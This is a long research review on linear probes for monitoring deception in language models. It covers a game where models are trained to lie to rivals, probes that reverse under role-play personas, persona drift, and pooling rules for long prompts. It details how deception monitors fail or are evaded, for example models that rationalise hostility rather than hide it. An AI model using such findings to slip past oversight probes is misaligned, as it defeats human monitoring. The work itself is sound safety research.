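There are four ways to pair a trial whose true bit is 1 with a trial whose true bit is 0. The trial whose true bit is 1 scores higher in only one pair, B against C, so the AUROC for the true bit is 0.25. In the other three pairs, the trial whose prescribed answer is 1 scores higher, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. A paper could use the same measurement to report that a truth probe failed or that a prescribed-answer probe worked fairly well. The result follows from the labels alone and holds for any model at any layer.

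Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already described this ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". A probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output. In the middle layers, such probes usually gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts too, but the probes became less predictable in later layers. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, against 0.867 for Alice, so the models had lost almost none of the information about the correct answer. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), probes trained under honest and lying instructions pointed in similar directions in the earlier layers and in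 opposite directions after layer 23.

### Training on allies and rivals

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The trained model lied on every rival trial. Jayabahu then trained two probes for the true bit, one on ally trials only and one on a mixture of ally and rival trials, and tested both on new rival trials. The table shows their AUROC at the final layer for this model and four others.

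| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with a different step and batch size | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

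The first row averages three training runs. The mixed probe ranked the rival trials perfectly in all three, so the activations that the ally-only probe ranked backwards still contained the true bit. Because the AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer sum to one, the ally-only probe's 0.006 for the true bit is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The ally-only probe had worked at earlier layers. In one run, its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and reached zero at layer 29 of 42.

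The reward-trained models in the last two rows told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer. Llama always reported 1 and Mistral always reported 0, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. On these trials, a probe that followed the prescribed answer would have scored below 0.5, and one that followed the model's own answer would have scored about 0.5 because that answer never varied. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 suggest that these two probes mostly followed the true bit, even though their training labels were as ambiguous as the others, so aliasing does not always reverse the score.

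The rate of lying doesn't predict a reversal either. In three other training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-only probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on at least 90% of trials, then collapsed. The instructed Gemma lied less often than that, yet its probe reversed almost completely. Among the models that reliably told allies the truth and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, every ally-only probe reversed at the final layer. Jayabahu presents this as a pattern in these experiments and doesn't claim that such behaviour always causes a reversal.

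### Why flipping the sign is not enough

Reversing the sign of the ally-only probe would raise its AUROC on Gemma's rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994. It would also make the probe rank ally trials backwards, so an operator would have to know which listener the model was addressing to choose the sign. The prompt contains this information in the game, but an operator monitoring for deception can't assume they will know when the model has a reason to deceive.

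The mixed probe also has a different direction from the ally-only probe. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes was between 0.53 and 0.59, an angle of 54 to 58°. At layers 4 and 8, it was above 0.9. It would be −1 if the mixed probe were the ally-only probe with its sign reversed.

In the Gaussian model of a confounder, with the prescribed answer as the confounder, a probe can reverse while still pointing within 60° of one that works. Suppose the true bit moves the activation by a, and the prescribed answer moves it by c at right angles. The ally-only probe points along the sum of the two and reverses on rival trials whenever c is larger than a. In a balanced mixture of ally and rival trials, the prescribed answer averages out, so the mixed probe points along the direction of the true bit. The cosine between the two probes is a/√(a²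 + c²). If c is 1.5 times a, the cosine is 0.55, an angle of about 56°, and the ally-only probe reverses while the mixed probe still ranks the trials correctly. Bürger and colleagues' explanation of negation has the same geometry, with the word "not" in place of the rival.

This can't be the full explanation. The four cosines are nearly equal, yet one comes from a model whose ally-only probe did not reverse. The probes also had far fewer training examples than dimensions, which alone could make their directions differ. The angles rule out a sign flip, but they don't identify what the ally-only probe reads.

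### One frozen probe or a new one for each prompt

A second experiment shows how a change in the probe can look like a change in the model. Jayabahu wrote 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value was wise to a strict order to lie every time. Jayabahu fitted a new ally-only probe for each prompt, and the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, these scores could suggest that some prompts made the model hide the bit.

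Jayabahu also trained a single ally-only probe on one of the prompts and applied it unchanged to the other 14. The AUROC of this frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the prompt with the largest gap between the two probes, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both scores came from the same activations on the same rival trials, so the gap must come from the probes. A validation set of honest behaviour could not have revealed it, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

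The prompts also changed the activations. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 alternative prompts moved the activations further from those of the reference prompt on rival trials than on ally trials. A refitted probe's score reflects both such changes and the new direction it learned, whereas a frozen probe's direction stays the same.

A frozen probe, by contrast, can fail because its direction no longer matches how the model represents the information, even though the information is still available. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Testing a frozen probe shows whether an existing monitor still works. To support a claim that the model has lost the truth, researchers need to test whether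 a refitted linear probe can find it, using training data that separates truth from its likely substitutes.

Model updates show why both measurements are useful. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) applied frozen probes for four safety-related properties to updated versions of two open models. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% of the test cases lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the method. Where Duan retrained the probe, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Most of the signal had survived, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

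Other updates leave a probe's direction largely usable. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text on base models and their post-trained versions. When a probe trained on one version was applied to the other and read the tokens of the text itself, it lost on average at most 0.15 of d′ at any depth. An update may still change a probe's false-positive rate even if it preserves the ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured AUROC changes of at most 0.0058 after public model updates, while the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case.

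### How far the game's result extends

Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may be reading a copy that attention carried to the last token. Jayabahu's inferred version of the game tests this by making the model work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed probe was still at chance at layers 8 and 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. At those two earlier layers, separate probes already detected perfectly which queue was longer and whether the rule set the bit to 1 when P held fewer items or more. The bit therefore seems to become readable only after the model has combined the comparison with the rule. A mixed probe trained on two wordings of the task scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings from layer 28 onwards.

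No experiment has reproduced the near-complete reversal with an inferred bit. The lowest ally-only AUROCs were 0.374 for Gemma and 0.285 for Qwen2.5-14B, and these models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials, respectively. Three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that lied to rivals about an inferred bit while telling allies the truth.

The comparison between probes was also unequal, because the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't repeat the experiment with equal numbers, so the larger training set may account for part of the improvement. But more ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the two labels agree on every ally trial. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. In the game, the model deceives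 with a single letter at a known position, so these results don't show how mixed training would work on a long reply.

A successful mixed probe doesn't prove that the model was hiding the truth. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample with two possible answers. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −1 when answer 1 is correct and −2 when it is wrong. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model always chooses it, and a probe can find the correct answer every time the model makes a mistake. The model has neither lost nor concealed this information, since its output scores contain it too, but the information never changes which answer the model chooses.

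In Jayabahu's experiments, the direction that detected truth better had less influence on behaviour. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma, on trials where the true bit was 1, pushing the activations along the ally-only direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals from 16% to 93%, while the mixed direction varied it only from 37% to 52%. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors showed a similar trade-off.

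### Labels that still agree

Aliasing in real training data is usually partial, and developers can measure it before they train a probe. Suppose that a model answers the same questions under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and that the deceptive instruction always calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree on a share

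½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the replies. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under Jayabahu's honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so they agreed completely. The more obedient the model, the harder it is to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

Mixed training separates two labels only if they disagree in some of the training examples. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples separated truth from the answer that one particular instruction called for. They did not separate truth from the role and claims introduced in a long conversation, and the probe's scores still reversed in those conversations.

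*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) identifies a confounder that does not require deception. A model's correct answers are usually also the ones it judges to be correct when asked. To separate the two, Lu collected right and wrong answers to the same questions from four models, asked each model whether it believed its own answer, and compared the wrong answers it endorsed with the right answers it rejected. Directions trained only on correctness in one subject, either mathematics or questions about films, tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in the other subject, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The rankings therefore matched the model's judgement, which Lu had not used in training.

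Lu then tried to separate correctness from the model's own judgement. Lu computed one direction from the difference between right and wrong answers, averaged equally over endorsed and rejected ones so that the model's judgement cancelled out. On the conflicting cases in the subject it was not trained on, this direction scored 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness. The two labels are opposites in those cases, so the scores again sum to one, and the same direction scored 0.559 to 0.833 for the model's judgement. It also scored below chance for correctness in seven of eight tests on new questions from the subject it was trained on.

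The secret-bit results probably differ because every model in the original game has the bit in its prompt, so a mixed probe has something to find. A model that confidently endorses a wrong answer may have no separate representation of the right one, and balancing the training labels cannot create one. Lu selected only questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them with high confidence, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

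## Whose beliefs a probe reports when the model plays a role

Before developers can balance a probe's training labels, they have to decide what counts as a lie when the model plays a character. Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is a flat-earther, and a user asks whether the Earth is a globe. If the model answers that the Earth is flat, the reply contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant but agrees with what the character believes. Whether the reply is a lie depends on whose beliefs the developer uses to label it.

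### Two definitions of a lie

Von Klinski and colleagues define lies relative to the beliefs of the default assistant, so they count the flat-earther's reply as a lie. They do this because a false claim can do the same damage whether the model is deceiving the user or staying in character. Under Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), an assistant's behaviour comes from one of the many characters that a language model learned to imitate in pretraining. Al Zami and colleagues note that a model could then deceive users by switching to a character who doesn't know the answer, although "no persona is ever lying". That character's denial is a lie only if it is judged by what the assistant knows, as it is under von Klinski and colleagues' definition.

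One argument for using the active character's beliefs is that they fit more closely with what people mean by lying. A novelist who asks for a flat-earther's monologue has not been deceived by it, and a monitor that flagged every such reply would raise many false alarms. The default assistant also has no beliefs about facts that exist only in the conversation. For example, a model playing a trader can represent, based on its prompt, that it used inside information, but asking the default assistant about that trade would reveal nothing.

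Hollinsworth and colleagues tie belief to the context instead of to a character. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once a minimal edit removes the pressure to lie, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training. A reply that contradicts a tool result therefore counts as a knowing falsehood, even if the tool was wrong and the reply is true. Role-play can still be ambiguous under these rules. A prompt to play a flat-earther looks like pressure to say something false, but a long story with its own facts could arguably count as evidence.

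A monitor that uses the assistant's beliefs needs a way to exempt fiction that users have asked for, while one that uses the character's beliefs needs a separate detector for harmful claims that the character believes.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

To test probes against the assistant's beliefs, von Klinski and colleagues wrote system prompts for 15 characters. Five are types of people who exist today, such as an astrologer; five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each prompt describes the character but contains no instructions on how to answer questions.

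Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 short replies. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. They also sampled five answers from the assistant to check that its belief was consistent.

In this collection, every true reply follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. The team therefore made a second version that puts both replies after the character prompt. For instance, two texts begin with the conspiracy theorist's prompt and a question about the Moon landing. One continues with the theorist's claim that the landing was filmed in Hollywood, and the other with the assistant's correct answer.

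The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true replies above false ones. It covers the team's own probe and five of the nine earlier probes the team ran (eight published designs and one adaptation to chat format). The last three columns are separate tests for confounders.

| Training data | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
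|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

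DolusChat contains about 130,000 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt. The same prompt comes before both kinds of reply, so a probe can't learn the label from the prompt alone, which probably helps explain why this probe hardly changed. It also performed well on the two Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955.

The probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell furthest, from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328. The character disagrees with the assistant on every question, so, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, an AUROC of 0.328 for the assistant's beliefs is 0.672 for the character's. On Gemma 4, the same kind of probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171, which is 0.829 for the character's beliefs. A developer who defined a lie by the character's beliefs might have called that result a success.

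### Truth against fitting the prompt

Moving a reply to another prompt makes it off-policy, which could have hurt the probes by itself. To check, the team also put both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false reply is the one that doesn't fit. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the instruction-pair probe 0.819, so off-policy text alone can't explain the failures. The probes' performance seems to depend on whether the true reply or the false one fits the prompt.

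The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let t be the part of a probe's separation, in units of noise, that comes from truth, and f the part that comes from fitting the prompt. The two add up after the assistant prompt and oppose each other after the character prompt. For the "Did you lie?" probe,

t + f = √2 Φ⁻¹(0.991) ≈ 3.35

t − f = √2 Φ⁻¹(0.328) ≈ −0.63

so t is about 1.4 and f about 2.0. Fitting the prompt counts for nearly one and a half times as much as truth. For the DolusChat probe, t is about 2.5 and f about 0.6. These are only estimates, because the AUROCs are averages over 15 characters and real noise is uneven. One older probe, also built from honest and untruthful instructions, doesn't fit the pattern at all. It scored 0.824 after the character prompt and 0.602 after the assistant prompt, which would make f negative.

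The three confounder tests try to separate the different things that fitting the prompt can mean. In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers have earned points for 16 rounds, so the next answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The prompt includes the correct answer beside each question, so a probe could pass by matching the reply to that text, without using the model's knowledge of numbers.

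The persona-belief test introduces a character such as Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and tells the model that its reply may agree or disagree with that belief. In the compliance test, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets. When the question is "What is 7+6?", the correct reply "(13)" breaks this rule and the wrong reply "[11]" follows it.

On Llama, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4 for compliance, so most of the probes rank a wrong sum in the right brackets above a correct sum in the wrong ones. The exception, which uses the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 but ranked replies backwards on the original collection (0.196). The "Did you lie?" probe favours true replies over those that match Nora's belief, but it also favours obedient replies over true ones. Its score of 0.672 for the characters' beliefs is therefore more likely to come from obedience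 than from a representation of what the character believes.

Probes' scores on the tests imperfectly predict their scores under character prompts. The DolusChat probe did worst on compliance but was the most stable of the earlier probes under character prompts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 under character prompts. Breaking a rule about brackets may produce different activations from stepping out of character. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that other confounders probably remain.

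### Training on true answers that disobey

The researchers' own probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the end-of-turn token. Two thirds of its training data are true and false statements, with and without "not", about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The other third is questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers prefill "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and label each answer by whether it is true. The models assign more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer they were told to give, so in these examples the true answer is neither the instructed one nor the likely one.

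The probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance were to be expected, because the team designed the training data to remove these two confounders. The persona-belief test is less direct, since the training data contains no characters with beliefs of their own. The characters' replies provide better evidence because they are varied sentences on unfamiliar subjects. With both replies after the character prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. But this test also sets truth against obedience and likelihood, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work with a confounder that nobody had anticipated.

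The added questions seem to explain most of the improvement. A version trained without facts about elements scored 0.975 on Llama, almost the same as the full probe. A probe trained on the same two subjects but without the disobedient answers scored 0.885.

Probes did worst when the model played fictional characters. With the Harry Potter wizard, AUROC fell to 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The team suggests that pretraining data describes fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

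### Statements the character reads

Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied what a model represents as true while it plays a historical character (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*). They put each statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token, so the model didn't have to make the claim itself. They compared two kinds of false statement rather than true and false replies. People of the character's time accepted one kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and would have rejected the other. Both are false today, so if role-play raises the probe's score more for the accepted statements, the character has affected what the probe detects.

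The team used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from the same periods. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the average score of false beliefs from the period only from about 0.38 to 0.43, while true statements that people of the time accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs presumably started well above 0 because they sound more plausible than ordinary false statements. Prompting also raised the scores of the character's own false beliefs relative to other false statements, but not enough to make them look true.

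The models' behaviour was consistent with this. When the researchers had a fine-tuned character assert a false belief and then told it that many experts disagreed, it defended the belief only 14.2% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues quote one character who backs down while staying in role, saying that the aether is beyond its competence.

More intensive training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the period's falsehoods by 0.124 on Llama, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56%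 of the false claims tested. The direction that separates true from false also rotated by roughly 55°, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original.

Using the default assistant's beliefs to identify lies can fail if training has changed those beliefs. A false claim may then agree with them, so by von Klinski and colleagues' definition it is no longer a lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a similar gap between two equally hostile models, one that hides its hostility and one that rationalises it. A probe for deceptive intent in Mistral 7B detected the first in 96% of cases and the second in 33%. A second probe, which read the boundary between the model's reasoning and its answer, detected 100% and 0%. This second probe detected both models when they processed hostile text written by someone else, so its failure seems to depend on the model producing its own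 justification.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between these studies. On Llama, Sturgeon and colleagues' plain-text probe worked in a chat template at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues' plain-text probe used layer 18, so its weak result on the characters may be due as much to the chat format as to role-play.

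### Preferences and traits that follow the character

A character's preferences seem to change a model's activations more readily than the character's false beliefs do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma 3 27B thousands of pairs of tasks, recorded which task it chose from each pair, and used these choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They trained a linear probe to predict this score from the model's activations at the end-of-turn token of the request. All the training data came from the model in its ordinary assistant role.

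They then prefilled replies that carried out 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same subjects. With the ordinary assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. With a prompt for an evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. To see whether the wording of the conversation could explain the reversal, they trained a second probe on activations from a text-embedding model. This probe scored the harmful tasks lower under both prompts, by 3.23 and 1.01. The reversal therefore probably reflects how the character values the tasks.

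A probe that detects what the model considers bad could thus give its most reassuring scores when an evil character is doing harm. Gilg and colleagues warn that deception probes face the same risk, because developers train them on one set of characters, but deception in deployment may come from very different characters.

The probe's predictions still correlated only weakly with the evil character's choices, at 0.24. The assistant's own preferences correlated with those choices at −0.15, so the probe was not just measuring the assistant's preferences. Transfer may also depend on how the character is created. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, probes did not transfer at all between the assistant and a version of the model fine-tuned to be a sadist.

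*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML workshop, 2026) found a related effect for personality traits. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness varied across several prompted characters, and the effectiveness of probes varied accordingly. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, concludes that refusal also depends on the character, and that late layers control whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

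### Drifting out of the assistant's character

A model can leave its default character even when no prompt tells it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role over up to 1,200 replies. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as the ordinary assistant minus its average across the roles. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character.

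Lu and colleagues then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's position on the axis thus depends mostly on what the user has just said. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a probe's reading can switch within a few turns, and their conversation about consciousness is the kind that causes drift.

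Models may be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared models' answers after long agentic coding sessions with their answers after filler text, and found drift in style and behaviour. It measured only the replies, so it doesn't show whether the activations moved along the same axis.

Drift makes harmful replies more likely. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen and the other models a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. To keep a model in character, they developed activation capping, which changes an activation h to

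h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 3, the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. If it is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a character by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the team's benchmarks.

Capping would do little to fix a typical deception probe. In Llama, capping acts on layers 56 to 71, while von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads layer 20, so capping can affect the probe only by changing the words of the reply. The axis could be more useful as a warning that the model has moved away from the characters the developer trained the probe on, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

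### Does the default belief survive?

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompted role-play is shallow and leaves the model's representation of truth largely intact. Von Klinski and colleagues' results support this conclusion insofar as a suitable probe can still recover the assistant's answer. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite in long conversations, even with a probe they had trained on opposite-day questions. Those questions closely resemble von Klinski and colleagues' disobedient answers.

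Both teams used Gemma 3 27B, so the model can't explain the disagreement, and some of their subjects were similar. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe still had an AUROC of 0.843 with a prompt for a "Quantum Manifestation Life Coach", whereas Lampinen and colleagues' probe ranked answers about chakras the wrong way round overall after the conversation on that subject. A one-line prompt may have less influence than many turns in which the model has already made false claims. But the probes also differ in their training questions, layers and tokens. Testing von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra script would help to decide between these explanations. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single-turn conversations and left longer ones to future work.

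Another difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's answers. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. It may matter more that a belief can remain in the model when one probe's score reverses, as in the secret-bit game. Another probe might therefore still have found the assistant's belief after the chakra conversation.

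Playing a role may also change a model's preferences more than its factual beliefs. To play an evil character, a model has to choose different actions, but it can use the same knowledge of chemistry or geography. That would explain why Gilg and colleagues' probe reversed while Sturgeon and colleagues' hardly changed, although nobody has compared the two kinds of probe on the same characters.

### Probes built from characters

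If characters account for much of the variation in a model's activations, a developer could use them to build the probe. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction for deception without any labelled lies. They also found the three directions along which the characters varied most and trained probes on each reply's position along them. A probe with only these three inputs is far less able to fit the quirks of its training data than one with thousands of weights.

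Across five deception datasets, the probes transferred better from most datasets to most others, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done badly. Accuracy fell in some cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset, and for a few pairs of datasets that already transferred well. Gains were broadly similar on five sycophancy datasets, and combining deceptive and sycophantic characters helped probes transfer between the two behaviours. Adding more characters did not consistently improve the results. The main experiments used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and some were repeated on one with 8 billion.

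Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama 3.3 70B. Like their instruction-pair probe, it ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge backwards, with an AUROC of 0.148 at layer 20. All eight deceptive characters deceive by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends not to know something. The team therefore added four characters who know an answer but deny knowing it, along with six honest ones.

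At the middle layer, the new direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models. It failed on Qwen, even with a second set of characters that Qwen played more reliably. On Llama, it beat the single-dataset probes, but an ordinary probe trained on all the other datasets together did equally well when the hazardous questions were excluded, with both scoring about 0.92.

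The improvement on denials came mostly from their wording. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." None of the directions built from characters separated these lies from the honest replies better than random directions could. To separate such replies, Al Zami and colleagues tried a direction based on knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, prefilled the same denials after all of them, and subtracted the average activation for one set from the average for the other. This direction distinguished lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

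Even where these directions ranked replies well, they missed most lies at a strict threshold. None of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

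## Combining many tokens into one alarm

A developer rarely knows in advance which tokens will carry the signal, because a user can put a harmful request anywhere in a long document and an agent can go wrong at any step of a task. In Doda's results, probes that read only the final token missed many buried requests, while a rule that let any single token raise the alarm flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest. Pooling rules lie between these extremes, and the choice among them matters more as texts get longer.

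### Five pooling rules

Let h_j be the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, and let s_j = w·h_j + b be the probe's score there. The table gives the main ways to turn these values into one number.

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s_j |
| Moving average | max over j of E_j, where E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1} and E_0 = 0 |
| Attention | Σ a_j (v·h_j), where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k) |
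| Maximum | max over j of s_j |
| Rolling window | max over all runs of T consecutive tokens of their mean score |

With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Scoring each token first lets a developer draw a heat map of the text (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

The moving average gives each new token a weight of α and shrinks the weight of all earlier tokens. With α = 0.5, it smooths independent noise as much as an average over three tokens would, and with α = 0.1, as much as an average over 19. It needs only one stored number, so it is convenient to use while a model is still writing.

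Attention pooling learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which determines how harmful each token looks. The weights add up to one. A developer can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator, so a new token doesn't require going back over the old ones.

Kramár and colleagues built two further rules from these parts. MultiMax learns several vectors v_1, v_2 and so on, finds the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the maxima:

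score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

where y_j is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Their rolling-window attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = max_t [ Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j ], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t.

This formula is for one pair of q and v, and the probe uses ten such pairs by default.

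### How length weakens the mean and raises the maximum

The Gaussian model shows what each rule costs. Suppose a harmful text contains ten tokens whose scores lie 2σ above the harmless level, while every token, harmful or not, has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Under mean pooling, the average scores of harmful and harmless texts differ by 10·2σ/n. Averaging n independent scores leaves noise of σ/√n, so

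d′ = (10·2σ/n) / (σ/√n) = 20/√n.

For a text of 100 tokens, d′ is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. For 10,000 tokens, d′ is 0.2 and the AUROC is 0.56, although the ten signal tokens are just as strong.

The maximum depends on the other tokens' extreme scores rather than their average. The highest of 100 harmless scores is on average about 2.5σ above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9σ above it. The highest of the ten signal tokens is at about 3.5σ, so in the longer text the top score usually comes from a harmless token.

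| Pooling | AUROC, 100 tokens | AUROC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Maximum | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Rolling window of ten, signal tokens adjacent | above 0.99 | about 0.99 |

Longer texts degrade the threshold more than the ranking. If an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless 100-token texts exceed it, a harmless 10,000-token text has a hundred times as many chances to exceed it, and the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

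A rolling window does so well in this example because all ten signal tokens fit inside it. Averaging over them keeps the full shift of 2σ and reduces the noise to σ/√10, so the shift from the harmless level is 6.3 times the noise. If the signal tokens are scattered so that each window contains only one, the shift within a window is 0.2σ against noise of 0.32σ, and the plain maximum works better. Real noise is also correlated between neighbouring tokens, since they share a topic and attention copies information between them, so averaging reduces it less than in this example.

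### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary security work. Almost all of the roughly 3,200 prompts in their training mixture were short, and 41 were multi-turn attacks. For the long tests, they surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns, while the matching harmless conversations discuss security without becoming malicious.

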